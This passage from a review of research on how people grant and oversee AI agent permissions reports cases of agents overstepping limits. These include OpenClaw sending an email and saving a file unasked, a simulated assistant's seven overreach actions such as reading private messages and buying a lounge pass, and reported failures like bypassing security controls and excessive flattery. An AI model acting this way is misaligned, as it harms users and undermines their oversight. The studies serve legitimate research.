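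People largely agreed on whether to share some kinds of data. If sharing counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the standard deviation peaks at about 0.5, when answers split evenly. It was 0.498 for account credentials, a nearly even split, and 0.125 for music listening history, which means that about 98% of the answers were the same.

Participants were also fairly consistent within an area, particularly for low-stakes data. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and in smart home tasks, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. Younger people and those more familiar with AI chose "always share" more often.

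Participants' stated worries predicted their sharing choices less reliably. Participants who named travel as a privacy concern chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel items, compared with 36.0% among all participants. For finance, the figures were almost identical, at 22.4% and 22.2%.

Wu and colleagues also built a system to predict people's "always" and "never" decisions. Using only people's background, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, it was right 66.9% of the time. Always predicting sharing would have been slightly more accurate, because 69.3% of the decisions were to share. The system's accuracy rose to 77.7% with the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests, and to 85.1% with all the available history. People's earlier choices therefore predicted their next ones much better than their general attitudes did.

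Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, reached a similar conclusion with data on 1,000 people from five studies, including this one. They asked nine AI models to predict people's answers about sharing data, and the best model was right only 40.4% of the time. Other information was often more useful for prediction than people's stated privacy attitudes. The low accuracy may partly reflect the models' weaknesses, so it doesn't prove that people's choices are unpredictable.

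### When the assistant asked for data it didn't need

In five of the 20 questions, Wu and colleagues included data that the task didn't require. Every question carried a warning that the assistant or a tool might collect unnecessary data. Many participants became more selective on those five questions. On the ordinary questions, 32% of participants never chose "never share", compared with 21.2% on the questions with unnecessary data.

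The proportion of people who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. This is weaker evidence of caution because people answered only a third as many questions involving unnecessary data, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share".

Participants had also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need. Their beliefs made a large difference to what they shared, as the combined answers for "always" and "just this time" show:

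| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Participants shared the data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. The researchers used descriptions of the tools to decide what each task needed, so a few of these answers may reflect reasonable disagreement. The data was also imaginary, and participants had already been asked questions that reminded them of their privacy worries.

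Still, the results show a problem with asking users to decide, because they may not know which data a task requires. If a permission prompt asks for a passport number to book a domestic flight, someone who doesn't know that the booking can go ahead without it will probably agree.

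## What people object to after using an agent

Permission prompts can lead people to approve things they don't need to, but people also object when an agent acts without asking. Pochampally and colleagues saw this in a study of 20 students, who rated OpenClaw immediately after each of five tasks.

### Five tasks with OpenClaw

All 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. They had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The researchers filled the agent's folders with invented documents and gave it a test email account, so no real professor received any email.

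The students first had OpenClaw find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, then write and send an email to a professor. Next, it compared three internship offers and drew up a two-day schedule. Finally, it identified the final version of an assignment and checked for missing materials. After each task, the students rated seven things from 1 to 5: success, trust, usefulness, transparency, how much supervision the agent needed, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result themselves.

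| Task | Stakes, according to the researchers | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask for approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule, but this difference was much smaller. Compared with the submission check, trust was 0.70 points lower for the email, while the wish for approval was 2.25 points higher. The students mostly still had moderate trust in the agent, but nearly all of them wanted it to ask before sending the email.

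Users didn't feel they had to watch the agent much more closely during the email task than during the others. The supervision rating was 2.60 for the email task and between 2.05 and 2.35 for the other tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Many users would apparently have been satisfied if the agent had asked them one question at the right moment.

### Irreversible actions that other people see

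The researchers conclude that trust drops more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when its stakes are high. An email reaches another person and can't be recalled. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could hurt a student's grade, yet the submission check scored much like the low-stakes tasks.

However, OpenClaw only named a file and didn't submit it, so the student could check the answer before acting on it. The researchers list this task as irreversible because a real submission would be, but the agent only gave advice. The comparison therefore shows that high stakes alone don't create a strong wish for approval when the agent only advises. If OpenClaw had uploaded the assignment without asking, students might have objected even more than they did to the email.

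The email also differed from the other tasks in several ways. It was the only action that affected anything outside the computer, it was sent in the student's name, and it could embarrass the student in front of a professor. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw the agent do more than find information. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Doing so would take an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently.

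*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using commercial agents, suggests that even reversible actions can annoy people. It concludes that agents can lose users' trust by rushing ahead on tasks that depend on personal taste, because users often work out what they want along the way.

### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people consider the result a success but object that the agent acted without their authorisation. One student thought it was risky to let OpenClaw send an email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". All 20 participants mentioned the missing confirmation when asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, and 18 wanted a preview.

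The email is an imperfect example of a successful result. Its mean success rating of 3.70 was the lowest of the five, and some students must have rated it below 4. Their trust may have fallen partly because they thought the email was mediocre. They may also have rated it lower because they hadn't seen it before it went out. A single success rating isn't enough to separate these explanations.

The researchers also inferred regret from students' written comments instead of asking them to rate how much they regretted using the agent. They had asked what was confusing or risky, which invited criticism. A student could name the missing preview as the riskiest part of a task and still not regret delegating it.

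### The students had asked for the email to be sent

The written scenario told students to have the agent draft and send the email, so the agent did not exceed its instructions by sending it. One student acknowledged this but still felt that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", because the email might have needed something added or left out.

The objection is reasonable because the email didn't exist when the student gave the instruction, so the student could agree to an email being sent but not to its exact wording. A person who asks an assistant to "write to the professor and send it" may likewise expect to see the letter first, especially if the assistant is new.

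But the instruction to send the email came from the researchers. Outside the study, a student who wanted to see the email first could have asked for a draft, and one who asked OpenClaw to send it might have been happy with that. The study is good evidence that these students wanted a final check before an email went out in their name, but weaker evidence that people regret instructions they chose themselves.

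OpenClaw also saved a schedule file without mentioning it, which is a clearer case of overreach. Of the 20 students, 8 wrote that the file surprised them. But the students' average rating for wanting to give approval was only 2.55, so most of them probably wanted the agent to tell them about the file rather than ask permission to create it.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw users on Reddit objected to repeated requests for approval, and to requests that appeared where they couldn't answer them, rather than to approval itself. The study used an AI model to classify 73,093 posts by people describing their own experience with OpenClaw. One user had a single rule for whatever the agent sent out, "nothing sends without a human". Another complained that the agent kept asking for permission to do things they had already told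 it to do.

### How this differs from distrust after an error

After an agent makes an error, people have reason to expect more errors, but that distrust should fade if the agent gets better at its work. A student who objects to an agent sending an email the student hasn't seen may already think the agent writes well, and would still object if it wrote better.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary errors discourage people from using an AI tool. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high, so it made sense to bid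 what they thought the chance was worth.

Participants bid an average of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Between one error and five, the average bid fell by $0.06, while the value would have fallen by $0.20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill.

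*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people react too little to an AI's successes and failures. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and changed their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified. If the results warranted lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, for example, a typical participant would have lowered it to about 70%.

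People also carried their opinion of the AI from one kind of task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The students showed no sign of this after the email. Their trust fell from 3.90 to 3.10 for the email, then rose to 3.95 for the next task, the internship comparison. The wish for approval rose from 2.85 to 4.65, then fell to 2.50. If the email had convinced them that OpenClaw was a bad agent, their trust should have stayed lower for the next task too.

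### Fears, safeguards and willingness to use it again

Before the session, 15 of the 20 students worried about security and unintended actions, 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, and 13 about wrong or invented answers. Listing these worries just beforehand may have made them especially alert to an agent acting on its own.

The participants' wish to keep control also predated the study. The researchers had chosen them from 64 students who answered a screening survey. Of those 64, only 6% preferred to delegate fully, while 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system and 33% preferred to do most of the work themselves with occasional help.

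After the tasks, 15 of the 20 participants wanted better previews, 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts, and 13 wanted better security guarantees. Nobody refused to use OpenClaw again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Participants' agreement that they would use it in future with the right safeguards averaged 4.45 out of 5, but their agreement that they were hesitant to connect it to their real accounts also averaged 3.85.

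The researchers expect less technical people to want at least as much confirmation as the students did. That is plausible, but people who have never thought about what an agent can do might not think to ask for a preview. The result also depends on the version of OpenClaw in the study, because the students would have had much less to object to if the agent had always shown them a draft.

### Whether seeing the plan helps

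Previews can prevent mistakes only if people notice the errors in them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant for everyday tasks that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

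The assistant had four versions. Participants could edit the plan in one, approve or correct every action in another, and do both in a third. In the last, the assistant did everything itself.

The original plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks looked well organised but had flaws. The currency plan, for instance, put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless the plan was edited. Among people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions, 89% trusted this plan to produce a correct result. After the assistant carried it out, 52% still trusted the outcome, which was wrong every time.

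He et al. counted trust in a plan as accurate if a participant trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted any other. Depending on the task and version, participants were accurate in 3% to 27% of cases for the three tasks with flawed original plans, and in 75% to 97% for the other three. Their average accuracy was about 50%. Someone who couldn't edit the plans and trusted all six would have scored exactly 50%, so participants showed almost no ability to tell good plans from flawed ones.

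This measure is somewhat harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The fully automatic assistant paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time, yet the measure counted anyone who trusted that plan as mistaken. Participants' ratings of outcomes, which don't have this problem, were correct about 65% of the time.

Editing the plan did not significantly affect how accurate participants' trust in the plan was, and approving each action did not significantly affect how accurate their trust in the outcome was. The exception was the alarm task, where editing made trust in the plan less accurate. Being involved did not change participants' general trust in the assistant, but it made the work more demanding. Participants who edited plans or checked actions were also less confident about the stage they were involved in.

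User involvement sometimes improved the results. For the trip, the plan was good, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't meet the request. When people could check each action, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%. But editing made some good plans worse. The original plans for the alarm, flight and trip all had the top quality score of 5, and after editing they averaged between 4.3 and 4.8.

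The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. An agent today would make far fewer of these mistakes, but people may not have improved as much at noticing the ones that remain. Previews of emails could work better than these plans, though, because a student can tell without technical knowledge that an email leaves out her main question. The currency flaw was obvious only to someone who remembered how the assistant turned steps into actions. The study shows that people can approve something without noticing what is wrong with it, but it gives no reason to drop previews.

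### What people say they would do after a costly mistake

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Sumsub, a company that sells identity verification, commissioned it, and Sumsub's *Four in Ten Greater China Consumers Report Negative Experiences* (2026) dates the survey to April 2026. Respondents considered what they would do if an agent made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date:

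- 55% would keep using it, but only for tasks that don't involve money
- 31% would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own
- 14% would stop using it

Blackbox concludes that people respond to failure by giving an agent less autonomy rather than by abandoning it. The answers fit that conclusion, but the survey had no suitable option for people who blamed the agent and still wanted to use it for everything, or for people who would let it keep booking hotels as long as it asked before paying. The second group could be large, since 77% of the same respondents preferred human approval before an agent acts.

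Sumsub also has a commercial interest in the answers to some of the other questions. For example, 78% of respondents said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust. Even in the hotel question, respondents were predicting how they would react to a loss they hadn't suffered.

### Reactions to real mistakes

More independent evidence also suggests that many people keep using AI after it fails them, although most of this evidence comes from people who still use it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which is about false answers from chatbots, 49% of participants said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had not known that chatbots invent things until they saw an example in the survey. A false answer also usually does less harm than a wrong booking, so the percentages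 may not apply to agents.

Ma and colleagues found that OpenClaw users rarely gave up on agents after repeated failures. Users instead changed the agent's model, changed the computer it ran on, or gave it easier work. This finding comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, not a count of all 73,093 posts. People who have deleted OpenClaw also have little reason to keep writing about it on Reddit, so the posts may underrepresent them.

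*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had experienced a failure with people who had only read about it. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, which sells agents, identified 23 kinds of failure in Reddit posts. They then gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of realistic cases, covering five kinds of failure per person, and asked how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

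People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who had not but thought it could happen. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage was limited or how to repair it. But the researchers recruited people who use agents often, so the sample left out anyone who had stopped using them after a bad experience. The failures people had experienced may also have been milder than the ones described.

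Participants rated bypassing security controls (4.24 out of 5) and exposing private information (4.14) as particularly serious failures. Unnecessary requests for permission were among the least serious, at 1.93. Participants judged acting on something consequential without asking to be both relatively serious and hard to notice. This supports the students' view that an agent should ask before sending an email, although each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings.

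Across the 23 kinds of failure, the ones people rated as more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61). OpenClaw's email was easy to notice because the students were watching for the result. If an agent quietly changes a file or passes on private data, the user may never find out, and so can't object to it in a survey.

Memory also limits what users report. Before reading any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific failure of this sort, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. Once they had read the descriptions, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An open question about what an agent has done wrong will therefore miss many failures that users would recognise from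 a description.

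## Whether people act as cautiously as they say

Many people say they want an agent to ask before it acts, but asking protects them only if they refuse the actions they don't want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

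Participants supervised a simulated assistant that sorted their inbox, arranged their travel to the airport and finished planning a trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the participant had asked, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants saw a plain-language description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

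Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving every action (34 people).** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Review by a model (44 people).** An AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- **Rules set in advance (35 people).** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

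The model never blocked anything, so participants made every refusal in its group. The results from that group show how people respond to a shorter list of requests. They don't measure how well a model could stop overreach alone.

| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
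| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. In the adjusted analysis, their rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than review by a model (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for making several comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely, only the difference from approving every action was still statistically significant.

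Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. The later recruits could have differed from the others, so Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 valid participants from the original recruitment. The gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, although only 16 of these participants were in the rules group.

### How the overreach got through

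The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". They had therefore postponed most of their decisions until the assistant was about to act.

Together, the participants faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules produced 199 requests, of which they approved 133 and refused 66. In total, 148 overreach actions went through, most of them because the participant had just approved them.

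The approval rates for the same seven actions show what people found acceptable:

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Review by a model | Rules group, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
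| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people with a "never" rule, who didn't get a request. For example, ten of the 35 people in the rules group had banned access to private information. Counting everyone in that group, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 (17 who approved the request and two with an "allow" rule). That is 54% rather than 74%, but still well above the 35% among people who were asked to approve every action. Across all seven actions, the assistant carried out 60% in the rules group and 40% in the group asked about every action.

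Yan can't say why the rules group approved more. Its members may have felt that an assistant following their own rules was already safe. Those who judged all 18 actions may also have thought the researcher expected them to refuse some. Yan tested neither explanation, and the three designs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of writing rules.

### What the approvals say about a wish for control

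Approving overreach isn't necessarily careless. Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, even if the participant would have welcomed it. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport did so, and it is hard to object to a call to confirm a flight.

These participants also got what "ask" offers, a chance to decide each time, and choosing it doesn't commit anyone to saying no. Similarly, poll respondents who prefer human approval before an agent acts say they want to be asked, but their answers don't show how often they would refuse.

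Comparing participants' earlier answers with their later decisions gives better evidence of a gap between words and behaviour. Before the simulated day, participants read eight short examples and chose whether the assistant should do each thing automatically, ask first or never do it. In the rules group, 56 later requests matched an example to which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these requests (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

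The wording may explain some of this. One example ended with "Should it read them on its own?", and someone who answered "never" could have meant only that the assistant shouldn't do it unasked. The page defined the options, which makes this misreading less likely. Participants may also have changed their minds once they saw a definite price of $12. At the end, Yan asked them whether each action that had run was fine or not what they wanted. Those answers would help distinguish a change of mind from a careless click, but the published results don't include them.

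A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both attempts to read bank transactions or messages without stopping anything the participants had asked for. Only ten people chose it, but they didn't know what would happen that day, and a similar ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride. Across all categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a particular person after the user has approved several.

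A ban also works only if software correctly identifies what an action does. Yan built a separate system that sorts agents' tools into categories by their descriptions. In a test with 120 tools, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was supposed to stop. Participants did not encounter such errors in the simulated day because it used fixed categories that the researcher had checked.

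Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. As in the group-chat experiment, feeling in control did not indicate better protection.

### What changes when the money is real

Nobody in the simulation could lose $25 or have their own messages read, so people might refuse more often in real use. Participants also had a reason to finish quickly, since they received $10 for about 11 minutes. Those in the rules group spent an average of nine seconds on each request.

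Real use could also make people less careful. The simulated day contained at most 18 requests, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading them. The experiment therefore can't show how much overreach people would approve at home. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because the stakes were equally unreal for everyone. Still, its result could also change if people thought harder about rules that governed their own data.

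### The claim that people distrust agents but use them anyway

*Survey Shows Many Consumers Distrust Agentic AI But Use It Anyway*, an article from the food industry news organisation The Food Institute, draws on a Riskified (2026) survey of 2,000 recent online shoppers in the US and UK. Of these, 55.0% were not comfortable with agents making purchases for them, and 61.5% had used AI tools to find products and get recommendations.

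At least 16.5% of respondents must belong to both groups, because the two percentages add up to 116.5%. These people aren't contradicting themselves by using AI for advice but refusing to let an agent buy. For example, a man can ask a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet, then buy a pair himself because he doesn't want software using his card.

A training executive quoted in the article makes roughly this point and calls the behaviour rational. He then wrongly describes the 55% who were uncomfortable with letting AI make purchases as willing to let it do so.

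"Using AI while shopping" covers a wide range of activities in Riskified's *Global Study* (2025). Of those surveyed, 73% had used AI in some way, including 45% for product ideas, 37% for review summaries and 32% for comparing prices. Only 13% had completed a purchase after an AI referral, and a referral still leaves the buying to the shopper. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase* reports that nearly 61 million US consumers start their online retail research with AI, but that 60% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were made on Amazon.

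Riskified's two surveys also had different samples, which may explain part of the apparent drop in comfort with agents that make purchases. The company surveyed more than 5,000 people worldwide in 2025 and only Americans and Britons in 2026.

To show that people use agents despite distrusting them, a researcher would have to ask the same people whether they distrust an agent with a particular act and whether they let it do that act. Du's survey comes closer than Riskified's because it found that many OpenClaw users were uneasy about relying on an agent they intended to keep using. But mixed feelings about the product don't show that they let OpenClaw do the particular things that worried them.

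### Who adopts agents

Companies' usage records show what people did, so they avoid the problem of survey respondents who count a chatbot as an agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed records from Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in agent. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity. The records cover millions of people and hundreds of millions of requests between July 9 and October 22, 2025.

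Perplexity opened Comet in July to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list, and to everyone on October 2. Users in the July group were about twice as likely to try the agent as those in the October group, and on average made nine times as many requests to it.

Part of that difference arises because the July group had access for about 105 days of the study and the October group for about 20. The July group still made roughly 1.7 times as many requests per day of access, though this is approximate because people didn't all start on the first day. The early users were keener, as one would expect of people who pay $200 a month or join a waiting list.

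Adoption was also much higher in richer and better-educated countries. The number of agent users per million inhabitants correlated at 0.85 with income per person and at 0.75 with average years of schooling (with adoption and income on logarithmic scales). These correlations compare countries, so they don't show that richer people within a country use agents more. People in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28% of agent users.

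Personal purposes accounted for 55% of requests to Comet's agent, professional ones for 30% and education for 16%. Many of these requests would call for little caution, such as help with exercises, the most common task at 9%, and searching for or filtering products, at 6%.

Yang and colleagues also excluded anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training, anyone who had deleted their account, and all requests made in the browser's private mode. They did this to protect users' privacy, but it means the study can't show how privacy-conscious people use an agent.

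The share of people who use an agent depends heavily on where they work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool and now also drafts documents and analyses data. All of them worked for OpenAI, some as paid contractors. They counted everyone who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the past 28 days:

| Type of user | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated |
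|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used agents, but they accounted for about a sixth of the text, partly because an agent generates a lot of text while working through a task. Measuring use by text therefore makes agents look far more popular among these people than they are. The distinction between agents and ChatGPT is also inexact, since ChatGPT can browse the web and run code too.

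OpenAI's staff may have the same kinds of worries as everyone else, but they also have unlimited use, colleagues who share tips and an employer that wants them to use Codex. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on such conditions as well as on what the model can do. A low adoption rate among the public therefore does not measure distrust.

### Who stops using them

The best-documented decline in use is ChatGPT Agent's. OpenAI launched it in July 2025 to carry out tasks such as buying ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, a technology news site, reported that four million paying subscribers, about 11% of the total, used it weekly around its launch, and that fewer than one million did a few months later.

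The Information's source, a person with knowledge of the project, said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. Du likewise found that users' intention to keep using OpenClaw depended more on its benefits than on their worries. But the source's account is one insider's explanation, not a survey of the three million who left, and some of them may have tried the agent and lost confidence in it. The two reasons may also overlap, since someone who would rather not give an agent her shopping password may find little for it to do.

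Other agents grew during the following year. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and The Next Web (2026), citing OpenAI executives, reports that they rose from 5 million at the end of May to roughly 8 million in mid-July. So people did not give up on agents in general. But such totals can hide many departures, because they still grow if more people join than leave.

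### Whether experience brings less checking

Yan's participants used their assistant for only a few minutes. The most detailed records of longer use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default required users to approve each action until August 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions.

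Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, because people who approve each step can refuse an action without interrupting. But people also interrupt for reasons other than safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.

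The comparison is also weak because only people who like Claude Code complete 750 sessions, and those who were uneasy about it may have left after ten. The share of sessions without approval could therefore rise even if no individual became less cautious. Following the same people from their first session onwards would separate changes in their caution from the effect of uneasy users leaving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve without thinking.

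A rate of 97% doesn't show that by itself, because it depends on what the agent asks for. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. With seven overreach actions in 18, they approved about 73% of all requests. If only one request in 100 had been overreach, the same behaviour would have given

0.99 × 94.1% + 0.01 × 40.3% ≈ 94%.

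Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Users may read plans more closely because plans appear less often and include more detail about what the agent will do.

Anthropic's better evidence of careless approval is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people read less carefully as they see more prompts. Another possible explanation is that the testers who reached 50 prompts had been clicking fastest all along.

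Neither the testers nor Yan's participants had anything of their own at risk, but the testers refused far less often than Yan's participants, 60% of whom approved every action. Yan's participants read short descriptions in everyday language, and seven of the 18 actions they saw were questionable, while the testers had to spot a single command in the middle of a programming job. Together, the results suggest that refusal depends heavily on how clear a request is and how many harmless ones surround it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor matters.

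Claude Code's users also differ greatly from the general public. Anthropic reports that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Most use it to write software, which they can test before anyone else depends on it. Someone whose agent emails a landlord can't test the email that way, so they may have good reason to keep checking the agent's work for longer.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. Before then, users had to choose to stop the prompts. Records of sessions without manual approval will now also include people who never changed the setting, so a further rise in these sessions won't show that users have become more trusting.

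## How to check what a survey can support

Readers can check several weaknesses of a survey with the numbers its authors publish. The quickest check is on sampling error.

### Margins of error

For a percentage from a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of respondents).

In SEON's survey of 2,026 US adults, half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,026) ≈ 0.022, or about 2 percentage points. With 24 respondents, the margin would be about 20 points, so a result of 50% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 30% to 70%.

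Blackbox's *Are AI Agents Rewriting The Consumer Adoption Curve?* draws on the Greater China survey of 1,050 consumers. Asked to choose the statement that best described how they take up new technology, only 24 respondents said they avoid it unless necessary. Blackbox rightly treats this group's answers as a rough indication. Their distrust of agents would be the most useful to measure, but the other 1,026 responses don't make the results for such a small group more reliable.

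The survey also asked 84 people who knew about agents to give their main reason for not using them. The most common answers were seeing no need and not knowing where to start, and Blackbox concludes that this looks more like an onboarding problem than rejection. With 84 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Each person could give only one reason, so the answers don't show how many had a second one, such as fear of losing money.

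Published margins are often wider than the formula gives. For the 5,119 people in the Pew survey of February 2026, the formula gives 1.4 points, but Gottfried and colleagues report 1.6. One reason is weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. A simple random sample of about 3,750 people would have the same 1.6-point margin.

### Why a larger sample doesn't cure a sample of enthusiasts

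The margin of error shrinks as a sample grows, but an error in who takes part does not. In Blackbox's sample, 76% placed themselves in the two groups that adopt technology earliest, compared with about half in the classic adoption curve. Suppose that 50% of such people and 20% of everyone else would let an agent buy things. If each group makes up half the public, the true figure is 35%. Blackbox's mix would give

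0.76 × 50% + 0.24 × 20% ≈ 43%.

With 1,050 respondents, the confidence interval around that result runs from about 40% to 46%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow it to between 42.5% and 43.1% but would not correct the error in the result.

Weighting can correct an unrepresentative sample if the pollster knows the real proportions and has enough people in every group. The most reluctant group makes up 16% of the classic adoption curve, so each of the 24 respondents in it would have to count about seven times, and a few unusual answers could shift the result. Weighting couldn't make Du's survey of OpenClaw users represent people who had refused to install it, because the sample contains none of them.

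Random samples can have a milder form of the same problem. Pew's response rate was 87% among the panel members it contacted for the February survey, but 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who dislike surveys also dislike handing over data, weighting by age and education would only partly correct for their absence.

### When answering style creates a link

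Two attitudes can correlate partly because the same people rated both on one questionnaire. Some people agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some try to sound consistent. Researchers call the resulting distortion common method bias.

In extreme cases, respondents say yes to everything. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a November 2024 Pew survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to take surveys online. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. On a separate trap question, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.

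Such answers matter most when the true figure is low. If 2% of the public had let an agent buy something, and 7% of respondents said yes regardless, the poll would report

0.93 × 2% + 7% ≈ 9%.

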